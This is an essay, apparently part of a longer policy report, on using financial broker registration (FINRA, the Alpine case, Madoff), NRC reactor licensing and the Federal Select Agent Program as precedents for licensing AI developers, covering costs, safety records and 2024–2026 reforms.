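An AI version of FINRA would face the same argument over seats, with far fewer companies to fill them. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, which often disagree with one another. If an AI body had six members, they would all know each other and would have to agree on rules for themselves.

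### Alpine and the limits of private power

Because membership is compulsory, expulsion from FINRA generally closes a firm. FINRA accused Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, of taking more than $54 million from clients through excessive fees and unauthorised seizures of their securities, according to Financial Planning's *Supreme court lets FINRA proceed with Alpine case*. FINRA then accused Alpine of more than 35,000 violations of an order to stop, and started a fast-track proceeding to expel it. Alpine denies wrongdoing and sued to stop the proceeding, asking the courts to decide whether a private body may close a firm in this way.

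According to Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*, Alpine made two alternative arguments. If FINRA is private, it has more government power than a private body may hold. If it is part of the government, nobody appointed its officers in the way the Constitution requires.

In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to ask for a review had run out. The court held that Alpine would probably win its argument under the private non-delegation doctrine, which lets a private body help enforce federal law only if a government agency supervises it and has the final say. In a fast-track case, FINRA could expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, and the firm might lose its customers and staff before the SEC could reverse a mistake. The court refused to stop FINRA's proceeding, and one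 judge dissented in part because he wanted to go further.

Notice & Comment's *DC Circuit Review* notes that the court avoided the larger constitutional questions. On 2 June 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left FINRA's structure intact but open to future challenges, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). Cahill's *Supreme Court Declines to Review Alpine Securities Challenge* (2025) reports that FINRA filed a rule change the same day to give firms facing certain sanctions more time to seek SEC review.

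Another challenge concerns the right to a jury. In 2024, in *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court held that defendants are entitled to a jury when the SEC seeks fines for securities fraud. The court that heard Smith's appeal said he "may well have been entitled" to one too, but did not decide because he had not raised the issue with the SEC first. If a later court finds that FINRA defendants have this right, FINRA could lose some of its ability to handle fraud cases quickly and cheaply. An industry body for AI that could shut a company out of the market would be legally safer if a government agency reviewed the decision before it took effect.

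### What the register shows about misconduct

Because every broker has a file, researchers can measure how often brokers get into trouble. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used BrokerCheck records from 2005 to 2015, covering about 1.2 million people. It counted complaints that ended in a payment to the customer, regulatory sanctions, dismissals over alleged wrongdoing, and some criminal and civil cases. About 7% of the people had at least one such record, and at some of the largest firms more than 15% did. About a third of those with a record had more than one.

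The records help predict misconduct. In an earlier version of the paper, Egan and colleagues found that people with past misconduct were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Firms dismissed about half of the offenders, but 44% of those who lost their jobs found work in the industry again within a year. On these figures, roughly seven in ten offenders were working in the industry a year later.

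Firms sometimes settle weak complaints to avoid the cost of fighting them, so a settlement doesn't always mean that the broker did something wrong. Complaint records also leave out customers who never noticed that a broker had cheated them. And they can't be used to estimate how much worse brokers would behave without registration, because there is no comparable group of unregistered brokers.

The study shows that publishing a record does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Egan and colleagues suggest that firms with bad records survive partly because their customers know less about finance. PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed* says that unsophisticated investors do not know the database exists. FINRA has since started to use the records itself. Under a rule that took effect in 2022, it can require a firm with an unusual amount of past misconduct to set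 aside money that customers with unpaid claims may later be able to collect.

### Madoff

Bernard Madoff registered his brokerage firm in 1960 and later chaired Nasdaq. He also took clients' money to invest, but for many years he bought no shares for them, sent them fabricated statements and paid withdrawals with other clients' deposits. The scheme collapsed in December 2008, when clients asked to withdraw more than he had. Their statements showed a total of about $65 billion.

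In *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009), the SEC Office of Inspector General concluded that the agency had received "more than ample information" in detailed complaints, and that none of its three examinations and two investigations was thorough. The office found no sign that Madoff had bribed or befriended the staff who worked on his case.

Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst who had tried to reproduce Madoff's results, sent several of the complaints. He pointed out that Madoff's stated strategy would have required more options contracts than existed on the exchange. SEC staff mostly looked for a different offence, trading ahead of customers' orders, and relied on documents that Madoff gave them. During one examination they drafted a letter to the NASD asking for independent records of his trades, but never sent it because they thought the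 data would take too long to review.

They could have checked with the central depository that records which firms hold which shares. On one day in January 2005, a single client fund's statement showed about $2.5 billion in shares of large companies, but the depository's records showed less than $18 million of such shares in the account of Madoff's firm.

Registering as an adviser did not expose Madoff's fraud. SEC staff had him register in 2006, after one of the investigations found that he had misled examiners about his advisory business. By early 2008 his Form ADV listed 23 client accounts and $17.1 billion under management, but he had thousands of clients. The SEC did not examine the advisory business after he registered. FINRA and the NASD had examined the brokerage side for years, but FINRA had no authority over advisers. Madoff also reassured hesitant investors by telling them that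 the SEC had examined him.

A register entry becomes evidence only when someone checks it against a record that the registered person does not control. Since the SEC tightened its rules at the end of 2009, many advisers who control clients' money have had to undergo such a check each year, in which an independent accountant makes a surprise visit to confirm that the assets exist.

An AI developer could similarly understate the computing power it used to train a model. If it rented the computers, the regulator could compare its entry with the cloud company's bills. A developer that owns its data centres would be harder to check, because the regulator could use its chip purchases and electricity use to estimate roughly how much computing it could have done, but not which model it had trained.

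## Nuclear power plants: a licence before operation

A company that wants to run a reactor must first convince the NRC that the plant will be safe enough, and it needs the NRC's permission for important changes for as long as the plant operates. Madoff, by contrast, could register as an adviser without anyone at the SEC examining his advisory business.

### Two routes to a licence

Most American reactors went through a two-step process that the NRC's predecessor introduced in 1956, known as Part 50 after its place in the federal regulations. The company first applies for a construction permit, with a preliminary design and a study of the site. NRC engineers review the application, and so does the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts. The company can then build while it finishes the design, and it applies for an operating licence when it can describe the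 final plant. People who live nearby can ask for a hearing at either stage.

The drawback is that the company spends most of the money for a plant before it knows whether it may operate it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion. In 1983 the county decided that nobody could evacuate the area in time, and it refused to take part in emergency planning. The NRC granted a full-power licence in April 1989, but by then the owner had agreed to close the plant, which never went into commercial operation.

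That same year the NRC added Part 52, under which it settles most questions before construction starts. A manufacturer can ask the NRC to certify a standard design, and a utility can then apply for a combined licence to build and operate a plant of that design. Opponents generally cannot reopen issues that the NRC settled when it certified the design. The licence lists tests and the result required for each, such as the flow that a pump must deliver, and the utility may not load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant has passed them all.

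Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia are the only operating reactors licensed under Part 52. They received their licences in February 2012, and Unit 3 began commercial operation in July 2023, about seven years late. The NRC had approved the design in such detail that the builders had to ask permission to depart from it. The NRC now says that some of these requests "may not have been important to safety", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026). Part 52 spares a company the risk of building a plant it can't operate, as happened at Shoreham, but it makes a mistake in the approved design more expensive to fix.

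### What the company has to show

The central document is the safety analysis report. It describes the site and the plant, then analyses a set of accidents that the plant must be able to withstand without a dangerous release of radiation.

One accident the company must analyse is a break in the largest pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor. The company assumes that the plant loses outside electricity at the same time and that the most important single piece of backup equipment also fails. It then calculates whether the remaining pumps can refill the reactor quickly enough. In a conventional reactor, the metal tubes that hold the uranium must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), because hotter metal reacts quickly with steam and turns brittle. The company must also show that someone standing at the edge of the site for the worst two hours would receive no more than a set dose of radiation.

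NRC engineers check the applicant's calculations, sometimes with their own computer models, and send written questions. SEC staff also send questions, but they ask only whether the company has told investors enough. The NRC has to decide whether there is "reasonable assurance" that the plant will adequately protect the public. That standard allows some risk and leaves much to the reviewers' judgement.

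### Running the plant

The licence comes with technical specifications, which are binding limits on how the company runs the plant. These include limits on temperature and pressure, the equipment that must be ready for use and how often staff must test it. A typical plant has to keep two emergency diesel generators ready for each reactor and start each one about once a month. If one breaks, the company usually has 72 hours to repair it. If the repair takes longer, operators must shut the reactor down within the next six hours and cool it within 36. The company needs the NRC's agreement before running the reactor any longer, even if a manager thinks it would be safe.

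The people who run a reactor also need individual licences. A reactor operator may work the controls, and a senior operator may also direct others. Candidates have a medical examination, sit a written test and take an operating test, part of it in a simulator where examiners stage equipment failures and accidents. The Series 7 examination for brokers has no equivalent of the operating test. An operator's licence lasts six years and applies to a particular plant, so an operator who moves to another plant has to qualify again. Licensed operators also take an operating test every year and a written test every two years.

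### Changing a licensed plant

A reactor may run for sixty years or more, and the company will replace much of its equipment in that time. The company must apply for an amendment to change the licence or the technical specifications. The NRC publishes the request, and the public can comment or ask for a hearing. The NRC can issue the amendment before the hearing if the change poses no significant hazard. To meet this test, the change must not significantly raise the likelihood or consequences of an accident, make a new kind of accident possible, or significantly reduce a safety margin.

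Reviewing an amendment for every minor change, such as a new valve, would take up too much of the NRC's time, so 10 CFR 50.59 sets out which changes a company may make without a licence amendment. The company's engineers first screen the change. According to the NRC, they need to do a full evaluation only if the change would adversely affect a function the plant's design relies on, how staff carry out that function, or the analysis that shows the function works.

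eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* lists the eight questions in the full evaluation. If the answer to any of them is yes, the company needs a licence amendment. Four concern whether the change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction that the safety report covers. Two concern whether it could cause a different type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result. The last two cover whether it would exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material, and whether it would depart from the safety report's method of analysis. If all eight answers are no, the company records its reasons and makes the change. It has to send the NRC a summary of such changes only once every two years.

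Suppose a plant's engineers use an approved computer program to calculate how hot the fuel would get after a pipe break, and they move the program from a mainframe to a workstation. If the two machines' results differ by less than 1% in every test case, which is within the calculation's margin of error, the results are "essentially the same" and the engineers do not need permission for the move. This example comes from comments on draft industry guidance in an NRC document.

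Now suppose the engineers want to replace the program with a newer one that models boiling more realistically. The old program calculated a peak temperature of 2,100°F, and the new one calculates 1,900°F. Unless the NRC has already approved the new program for this purpose, the company needs a licence amendment, even though nothing in the plant has changed and the new figure may well be more accurate. When the NRC licensed the plant, it may have been counting on the old program's tendency to overestimate the temperature as a safety margin. The company could use the lower figure to argue that it had room to run the reactor harder.

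The best-known failure under this rule happened at San Onofre in California. The plant's steam generators were about 65 feet tall. Hot water from the reactor ran through thousands of thin tubes inside them and boiled other water to drive a turbine. Southern California Edison began replacing the generators in 2009 with a modified design, and concluded that it did not need a licence amendment. According to KPBS, the plant shut down in January 2012 after a minor radiation leak, and hundreds of tubes in the nearly new generators were found to be damaged. World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* reports that the NRC blamed vibration caused by the design changes. Edison closed the plant permanently in 2013.

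The NRC's inspector general later found "no assurance" that the agency had been right to accept Edison's decision, according to The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight*. A former NRC official told investigators that an amendment review might have caught the flaw, according to Utility Dive. A review might also have missed it, because the error was in computer codes used to design the generators. Lee (2014), in *San Onofre Report Faults Oversight by Regulators*, reports that 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had replaced them without prior approval since 1989, while six had used the amendment process. Reviewing every replacement would have required dozens of extra reviews for a chance of stopping one disastrous design.

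In July 2026 the NRC proposed to loosen the test for which changes need its approval. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let a company show that a change adds very little risk by using a probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure rates of individual parts to estimate how often a reactor's core would be damaged. A company could also switch to a new method of analysis without asking the NRC, as long as the NRC had approved its procedure for checking that kind of model. The NRC argues, reasonably, that the present rule discourages companies from adopting better tools. But the failure at San Onofre came from faulty modelling, and under the proposal the NRC would check models less often. A licence for AI models would also need a rule for which changes require approval, because developers revise their models far more often than utilities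 replace steam generators.

### What a review costs

The NRC recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) gives its hourly charge for professional staff as about $318. At that rate, a 100,000-hour review would cost the applicant $31.8 million. Dave and colleagues, who want AI agents to handle much of the correspondence between applicants and the NRC, estimate that reviewing an advanced reactor takes 42 months and costs $89 million.

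The usual example of an expensive review is the NRC's review of NuScale's small reactor, which a factory could build in modules. NuScale applied for certification at the end of 2016, the NRC finished its technical review in August 2020, and the certification took effect in February 2023. Dave and colleagues report that NuScale spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour on its application, and that the review generated about 4,000 formal requests for information.

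Some of the $500 million often quoted as the price of regulation paid for engineering that any careful buyer would have wanted. NuScale caused some of the delay by redesigning valves in the emergency cooling system during the review, so reviewers had to revisit work they had already done. The rules caused other delays, because the NRC had no clear definition of a "credible" event and the two sides argued over which accidents the design had to withstand.

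NuScale's certification did not lead to a power plant. By the time it took effect, the company wanted to sell a more powerful version of its reactor that needed another approval. NuScale's first customer, a group of utilities based in Utah, cancelled its project in November 2023 after the expected price of the electricity rose sharply.

### Why reactors became so expensive to build

Review fees are small compared with the billions of dollars it costs to build a large reactor. The more serious criticism of the NRC is that its rules made reactors too expensive to build.

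Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. They used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if each plant had been built in a single night. American costs rose steeply for reactors begun in the late 1960s and 1970s, and most of all for those still under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Costs rose much less in most of the other countries, and fell in South Korea. Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

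If that is right, something about the United States made its reactors expensive. Regulation is an obvious possible cause, but differences in how the two countries built reactors may also explain the gap. South Korea built similar designs repeatedly with the same utility and suppliers, while American utilities ordered many different designs from competing firms. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that the study should have counted interest, because much of the cost of delay is interest. They also objected to its use of early demonstration plants and plants that manufacturers had sold at fixed prices, since those figures are a poor guide to what a commercial reactor cost.

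*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the construction costs of American plants. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from soft costs, such as engineering and the supervision of workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. At recent plants, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry expected.

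Both sides can use these figures. A site may need more supervisors because it is badly run, or because the rules require signed records for every important weld. When the NRC changed its requirements in the 1970s, companies had to redesign and sometimes rebuild half-finished plants, and that work also appears in the figures as engineering and low productivity. Regulation was probably a major cause of the American increase, especially when the rules changed during construction. It explains Vogtle less well, because the builders there started with an unfinished design and the reactor's manufacturer went bankrupt in 2017.

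### What the safety record can show

American power reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) since Three Mile Island without another core meltdown. This is a good record, but it is only weak evidence of how safe the plants are.

The NRC uses one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years as a benchmark. At that rate, 4,500 reactor-years would produce 0.45 cases on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 64%. At three times that rate, the average would be about 1.35 and the chance of seeing none would still be about 26%. A record with no cases would rule out a rate much above one case per 1,500 reactor-years with reasonable confidence, but it would not be enough to distinguish plants that meet the benchmark from plants that miss it by a factor of three.

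It is even harder to say how much of the record is due to licensing, because the United States has no unlicensed power reactors for comparison. Owners have their own reasons to be careful, since a meltdown destroys an asset worth billions, and the industry also polices itself. Two foreign accidents give indirect evidence that a weak regulator is dangerous, though they cannot show how much any particular American rule improves safety. A Japanese parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima accident was man-made, and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner. The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl had a dangerous design and lacked a Western-style containment building.

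Supporters of strict licensing argue that the lack of accidents is what the rules were meant to achieve. They add that another meltdown would do enormous damage and could end public support for the industry. Critics say this argument ignores the harm from the coal and gas plants that utilities built instead of reactors. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution worldwide between 1971 and 2009. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. If regulation was the reason, it may have led to many deaths, but slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates were also important causes.

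The critics have the better evidence on cost, because cancelled and late plants are easy to observe. The rules may still have made plants much safer, since even a large safety benefit would be almost impossible to observe. It makes sense to examine the rules one at a time. Some, such as the one that requires a company to ask before using a better computer program, look hard to defend in their present form.

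### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024 with support from both parties. It cut hourly fees for companies developing advanced reactors and required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. It also set a 25-month limit on licensing decisions for certain new reactors at existing nuclear sites.

President Trump went much further in Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025. The order gave the NRC 18 months to decide applications for new reactors and a year to decide applications to keep existing ones running. It also required a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations, with proposals due in nine months and final rules in 18, by November 2026.

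A third route to a licence, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. Congress had asked for it in 2019. The older rules were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so a company with a gas-cooled design had to request exemptions from requirements that made no sense for that design. Part 53 sets safety goals that any type of reactor can meet, and applicants may still choose Part 50 or Part 52.

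The largest package of changes came out on 1 July 2026, more than four months after the order's deadline for proposals. The 553-page package includes the changes to 50.59. It would also let companies start some construction work sooner and renew operating licences for up to 40 years at a time instead of 20. The NRC expects it to save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion. Power Magazine reports that NRC chairman Ho Nieh expected the commissioners to review the final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, so this package has missed the final deadline too.

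A separate proposal would abolish the rule that plants must keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" even when those doses are already below the legal limits. The NRC says the rule has led companies to spend too much on reducing very small doses. The agency would rely on numerical limits and thresholds instead.

Other changes are already final. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that in October the NRC agreed to let applicants use test data from demonstration reactors run under the Energy and War departments. Applicants must still point out any differences that could affect safety. The NRC also adopted a rule meant to finish most contested hearings in about a year. In November it announced that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would concentrate on new designs and other important safety questions, according to Newsroom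 America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

Reviews have become faster. On 9 November, after a review on an 18-month schedule, the NRC issued a construction permit for Long Mott, a plant with four gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas. August (2026), in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump*, reports that Long Mott was the third advanced reactor project the NRC had cleared for construction that year. Dow has not decided whether to build the plant.

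Congress created the NRC to separate safety regulation from the promotion of nuclear power, but President Trump has now ordered it to help expand nuclear power. He dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. A year later the Supreme Court gave the president new power over independent agencies, and critics fear he could use the ruling against the NRC (Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026), in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*). Nieh argues that "independence does not mean isolation" and that rising demand for electricity requires faster decisions (Acharya (2026), in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*).

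The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which campaigns for new reactors, also told the NRC that it must keep its protections for health and the environment, according to McGuire. In September two senior Democrats, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, wrote to Nieh about the combined effect of 27 rulemakings. In the letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they asked what would lead the NRC to restore a requirement it had dropped. Democrats won control of Congress in November and can press the question from January.

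Even if the reforms raised the rate of core damage to three times the benchmark, the country's 94 reactors would average only about one such accident every 35 years, so any useful warning would have to come from smaller failures.

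## Pathogen laboratories: a licence for listed agents and vetted people

The Federal Select Agent Program has to approve a laboratory before it receives a vial of a listed agent, because the laboratory can become dangerous the day the vial arrives. A reactor takes years to build, so the NRC has time to review it before any fuel arrives.

### How a laboratory gets permission

Suppose a university wants to test new antibiotics against plague. The bacterium that causes plague is on the programme's list, along with the Ebola virus, the poison ricin and the foot-and-mouth virus, which threatens cattle rather than people. The CDC oversees agents that endanger people, APHIS oversees those that endanger crops and livestock, and the two agencies jointly oversee those that do both. The plague bacterium is also in Tier 1, the group of agents that officials think carry the greatest risk of deliberate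 misuse and could kill many people or badly damage the economy. The Federal Select Agent Program reports that 119 of the 230 organisations registered in 2024 were allowed to hold a Tier 1 agent.

The university's application lists the agents, the people, the rooms and the planned work. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, which covers only what the application described. If the professor in charge later wants to add a room, an agent or a new line of research, the programme has to approve an amendment. It approved 960 amendments in 2024, of which 551 changed the aims or supporting documents of existing research. The university must renew its registration at least every three years.

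The university must appoint a responsible official, who answers to the programme for compliance. According to *Catching bugs*, a case study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), the official writes a security plan against theft, a biosafety plan against infection, and an incident plan for when either fails, then trains the staff and holds a drill at least once a year. Federal rules require the official to be present at the site, so the university cannot appoint a consultant in another city.

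Everyone who will have access to the plague bacteria must pass an FBI records check, and a pass is valid for three years. The FBI looks for specific legal bars, such as a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, and does not assess character. Of the 18 people who failed in 2024, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had such convictions and three were illegal drug users. Four of the 18 appealed, and all lost.

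To get its first sample, the university asks the programme to approve the transfer. The supplier may send plague only to a laboratory registered for plague. The university must confirm delivery within two business days and report the parcel if it is more than 48 hours late. Officials can therefore compare the sender's and recipient's records, which nobody did with Madoff's trades. The programme approved 231 transfers in 2024, and laboratories cancelled 47 before shipping.

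Once the vials are in the freezer, the university has to keep an inventory that shows where each came from, where it is and who has moved it. The inventory would reveal a missing vial, but not whether someone had taken a trace of bacteria from one and grown more elsewhere.

### Experiments that need separate approval

The professor may want to grow plague in slowly rising doses of an antibiotic to see how soon it becomes resistant. If doctors rely on that drug, the experiment could produce plague that they cannot treat. Although the university is already registered to work with plague, it would need separate approval for this experiment.

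The rules define three types of restricted experiment. The first is giving a listed agent a drug resistance that it is not known to acquire naturally, if this could make the disease harder to control. The second is making DNA that encodes an extremely potent listed toxin, currently only botulinum toxin. The third is combining the virus that causes COVID-19 with the genes that make the original SARS virus dangerous, or the reverse.

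Few laboratories seek to do restricted work. From January 2014 to December 2021, the CDC received 113 requests, according to research that Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite. Only 20 met the definition of restricted work, and the CDC refused eight of those because the work could have compromised the control of human disease. Nine of 276 registered organisations were proposing or doing restricted work. In 2024 the programme approved both requests it received, which were to make botulinum toxin by genetic engineering.

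The 93 requests that fell outside the definition suggest that scientists ask when they are unsure, as a regulator would want. The eight refusals are some of the clearest evidence that the programme changes what laboratories do, although some of the scientists who were refused might have dropped or redesigned the experiment anyway.

### How the controls grew

The 1996 law covered only transfers of listed agents. In October 2001, weeks after the first anthrax letters, the USA PATRIOT Act made it a crime for certain groups of people, such as those with serious convictions, to possess listed agents. The 2002 Act provided a way to enforce this ban by requiring possessors to register and their staff to pass FBI checks.

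These checks would probably not have stopped the man the FBI eventually blamed for the letters, because he had authorised access and no criminal record. In 2010 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had sent them. He had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from.

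President Obama ordered the agencies in 2010 to divide the list into tiers, and stricter rules for Tier 1 followed in 2012. A laboratory with a Tier 1 agent must assess whether each person is suitable before giving them access, continue to assess them afterwards, and give colleagues a way to report worrying behaviour. The government decides whether a person may legally have access, but the employer judges their suitability because it sees them every day. The laboratory also needs at least three physical barriers around the agent and guards or police who can normally arrive within 15 minutes.

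### Results

From 2003 to 2016, the programme suspended or revoked ten organisations' registrations over serious violations, according to GAO figures that Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite. They call this a reasonably high proportion of the roughly 300 organisations registered in 2016, but the ten cases were spread over 14 years. In an average year, the programme therefore acted against about one organisation in 400, and a smaller share in the early years, when more were registered.

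A low figure could mean that laboratories follow the rules or that officials hesitate to punish them. The programme often prefers a milder measure, in which a laboratory with serious problems agrees to a plan for fixing them and officials monitor its progress. One organisation entered such a plan in 2024, and another had been in one since 2020.

The programme has stopped work at an important government laboratory. In May 2018 a flood wrecked the plant that sterilised waste water at Fort Detrick, and the laboratory switched to a chemical system. In July 2019 the CDC halted the laboratory's select agent research after finding that the new system did not meet the required standard and that some staff had not followed procedures. Full operations did not resume until the following spring.

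Since 2003, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers and caused no reported illness among the public, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. As with reactors, there is no unregulated group for comparison. The record also depends on what counts as a select agent. In 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist at the University of Chicago, died after catching plague from a weakened strain in his laboratory. The strain could not absorb enough iron to harm most people, but Casadaban had an undiagnosed condition that overloads the body with iron. His death is not counted in the programme's record because officials had excluded the strain from the rules as too weak to be dangerous.

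### The burden on research

A senior official at a high-containment laboratory told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that one of her researchers expected to wait a year for registration. Some applicants wait much longer. Two applications still pending at the start of 2024 dated from 2019. The programme approved one during 2024, and the other applicant withdrew. Officials are not responsible for all the delay, because an applicant may spend part of this time building or repairing its laboratory.

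The rules also cost laboratories money. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had used research funds for required security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules were affecting their ability to collaborate. A former inspector told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that most researchers avoid select agents because of the paperwork, and gave the example of a professor of infectious diseases at her own institution.

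Research on these agents nevertheless grew. Dias and colleagues (2010) compared papers on anthrax and Ebola with papers on *Klebsiella*, a common bacterium not on the list, and found that more people published on anthrax and Ebola after 2002 than before. However, each paper cost roughly two to five times as much in research grants, and authors left the field more often than *Klebsiella* researchers did. The government was spending heavily on biodefence in those years, which attracted new researchers and may also have paid for less productive work. The study therefore cannot show how much research the same money would have produced without the rules. A 2015 literature review, which Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite, also found the evidence contradictory. The rules clearly made research more expensive, but nobody has shown that they prevented a vaccine or treatment.

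### What a list leaves out

A list can include only agents already known to be dangerous. An experiment might turn a fairly harmless virus into one that could start a pandemic, and the new virus would not be on the list. Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider this the programme's main weakness, and the three current and former insiders they interviewed agreed.

The rules on restricted experiments close only a small part of this gap. In 2011, research teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin reported that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Bird flu was already on the list because it kills poultry, but making a virus more contagious was not a restricted type of experiment, and it still isn't. Officials added the SARS and COVID hybrids to the restricted experiments in 2021, but each further dangerous line of research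 would need its own rule.

Officials could instead regulate any microbe whose genes suggest that it would be dangerous. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the federal government, concluded that it would take decades, and perhaps more than a century, before anyone could predict danger from a genetic sequence with enough certainty for a legal rule. How much harm a microbe does depends on its host and surroundings, and on whether doctors have a treatment. The committee also warned that a method for recognising dangerous sequences would help people design them. It suggested that officials keep a database of worrying sequences to prompt a closer look.

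Lists do have the advantage of clarity. In a 2009 survey of American biodefence researchers, 41% preferred the programme's rules to the more flexible federal biosafety handbook, though Anderson-Samways and Acharya could not find out what the other 59% thought. But even a list can be ambiguous, because biologists do not always agree on where one species ends and another begins. By 2016, such doubts had led to the destruction of microbe collections in thirteen documented cases.

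The law also requires a review of the list every two years to keep it up to date, but APHIS's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024) completed a review with a 2019 docket number. In January 2025 the agencies removed the three species of *Brucella*, the agents that laboratories had most often registered with the CDC.

### Canada and Britain

In Canada, a laboratory needs a licence for most work with human pathogens, not just the especially dangerous ones. A research laboratory must also give the government a plan for controlling its risks, including the risk that its work will create a more dangerous pathogen. Scientists must tell the licence holder and the laboratory's biological safety officer about any work that could make a pathogen more harmful or contagious. Canada also has stricter rules for a list of security-sensitive agents, but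 these account for only 0.2% of the laboratory work it regulates, according to Anderson-Samways and Acharya.

This system covers much more than the American one, but it depends on people recognising a danger when they hear about it. In 2016 a team at the University of Alberta built the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox thought to be extinct in nature, from DNA fragments ordered by post. Critics feared that the work would help someone recreate smallpox. The team had told the Canadian authorities about its plans, but a World Health Organization committee later said that the authorities might not have fully appreciated the project's significance.

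Britain requires a risk assessment before anyone genetically modifies a pathogen, and the result determines how secure the laboratory must be. The Health and Safety Executive enforces the rule, chooses which laboratories to inspect based on the risk they pose, and can consult committees of outside experts. The rule's weakness is that it is tied to one technique, genetic modification, while scientists can also change a virus by passing it repeatedly from animal to animal and letting it evolve. Anderson-Samways and Acharya suspect that British rules do not cover such experiments, though they base this on interviews with two experts. Separate British rules require laboratories to notify the government before they hold agents that are on a security list.

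Britain also had a serious accident at a licensed site in 2007, when the foot-and-mouth virus escaped through leaking drains at Pirbright and infected nearby farms. The site housed a research institute and a vaccine company. The agriculture department licensed the work and paid for much of the institute's research, a conflict of interest like the one that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. The government later moved regulation of such laboratories to the Health and Safety Executive.

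### American policy since May 2025

The United States has tried to control dangerous experiments on unlisted agents through research grants. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in certain ways. The order set a 120-day deadline for a new policy, but the White House did not issue one until July 2026. The new policy replaces one from 2024, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*.

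The policy, published by the United States Government (2026), bans federal funding for research that seeks or risks any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes are:

- making an agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- helping it resist treatment or avoid detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
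- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent, which would include horsepox if it is in fact extinct

Unlike the select agent rules, the ban applies to any biological agent. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a move from a limited list to an approach based on the consequences of research.

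Scientists must state in writing whether their proposal falls under the policy. If it might, a new independent body reviews it, with a target of 90 days, and the funding agency decides. The body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists said fell outside the policy. Anyone whose experiment unexpectedly appears to meet the definition must stop and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report it can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

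It is hard to decide what "could" seriously harm society. Even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The American Society for Microbiology says the policy will make it harder to respond to outbreaks (CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Officials have already shown how broadly they may read such terms. About half of the 40 projects they suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, as Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) notes. Those projects will remain suspended until the funding agencies issue guidance, due by mid-January 2027, and set up the review body.

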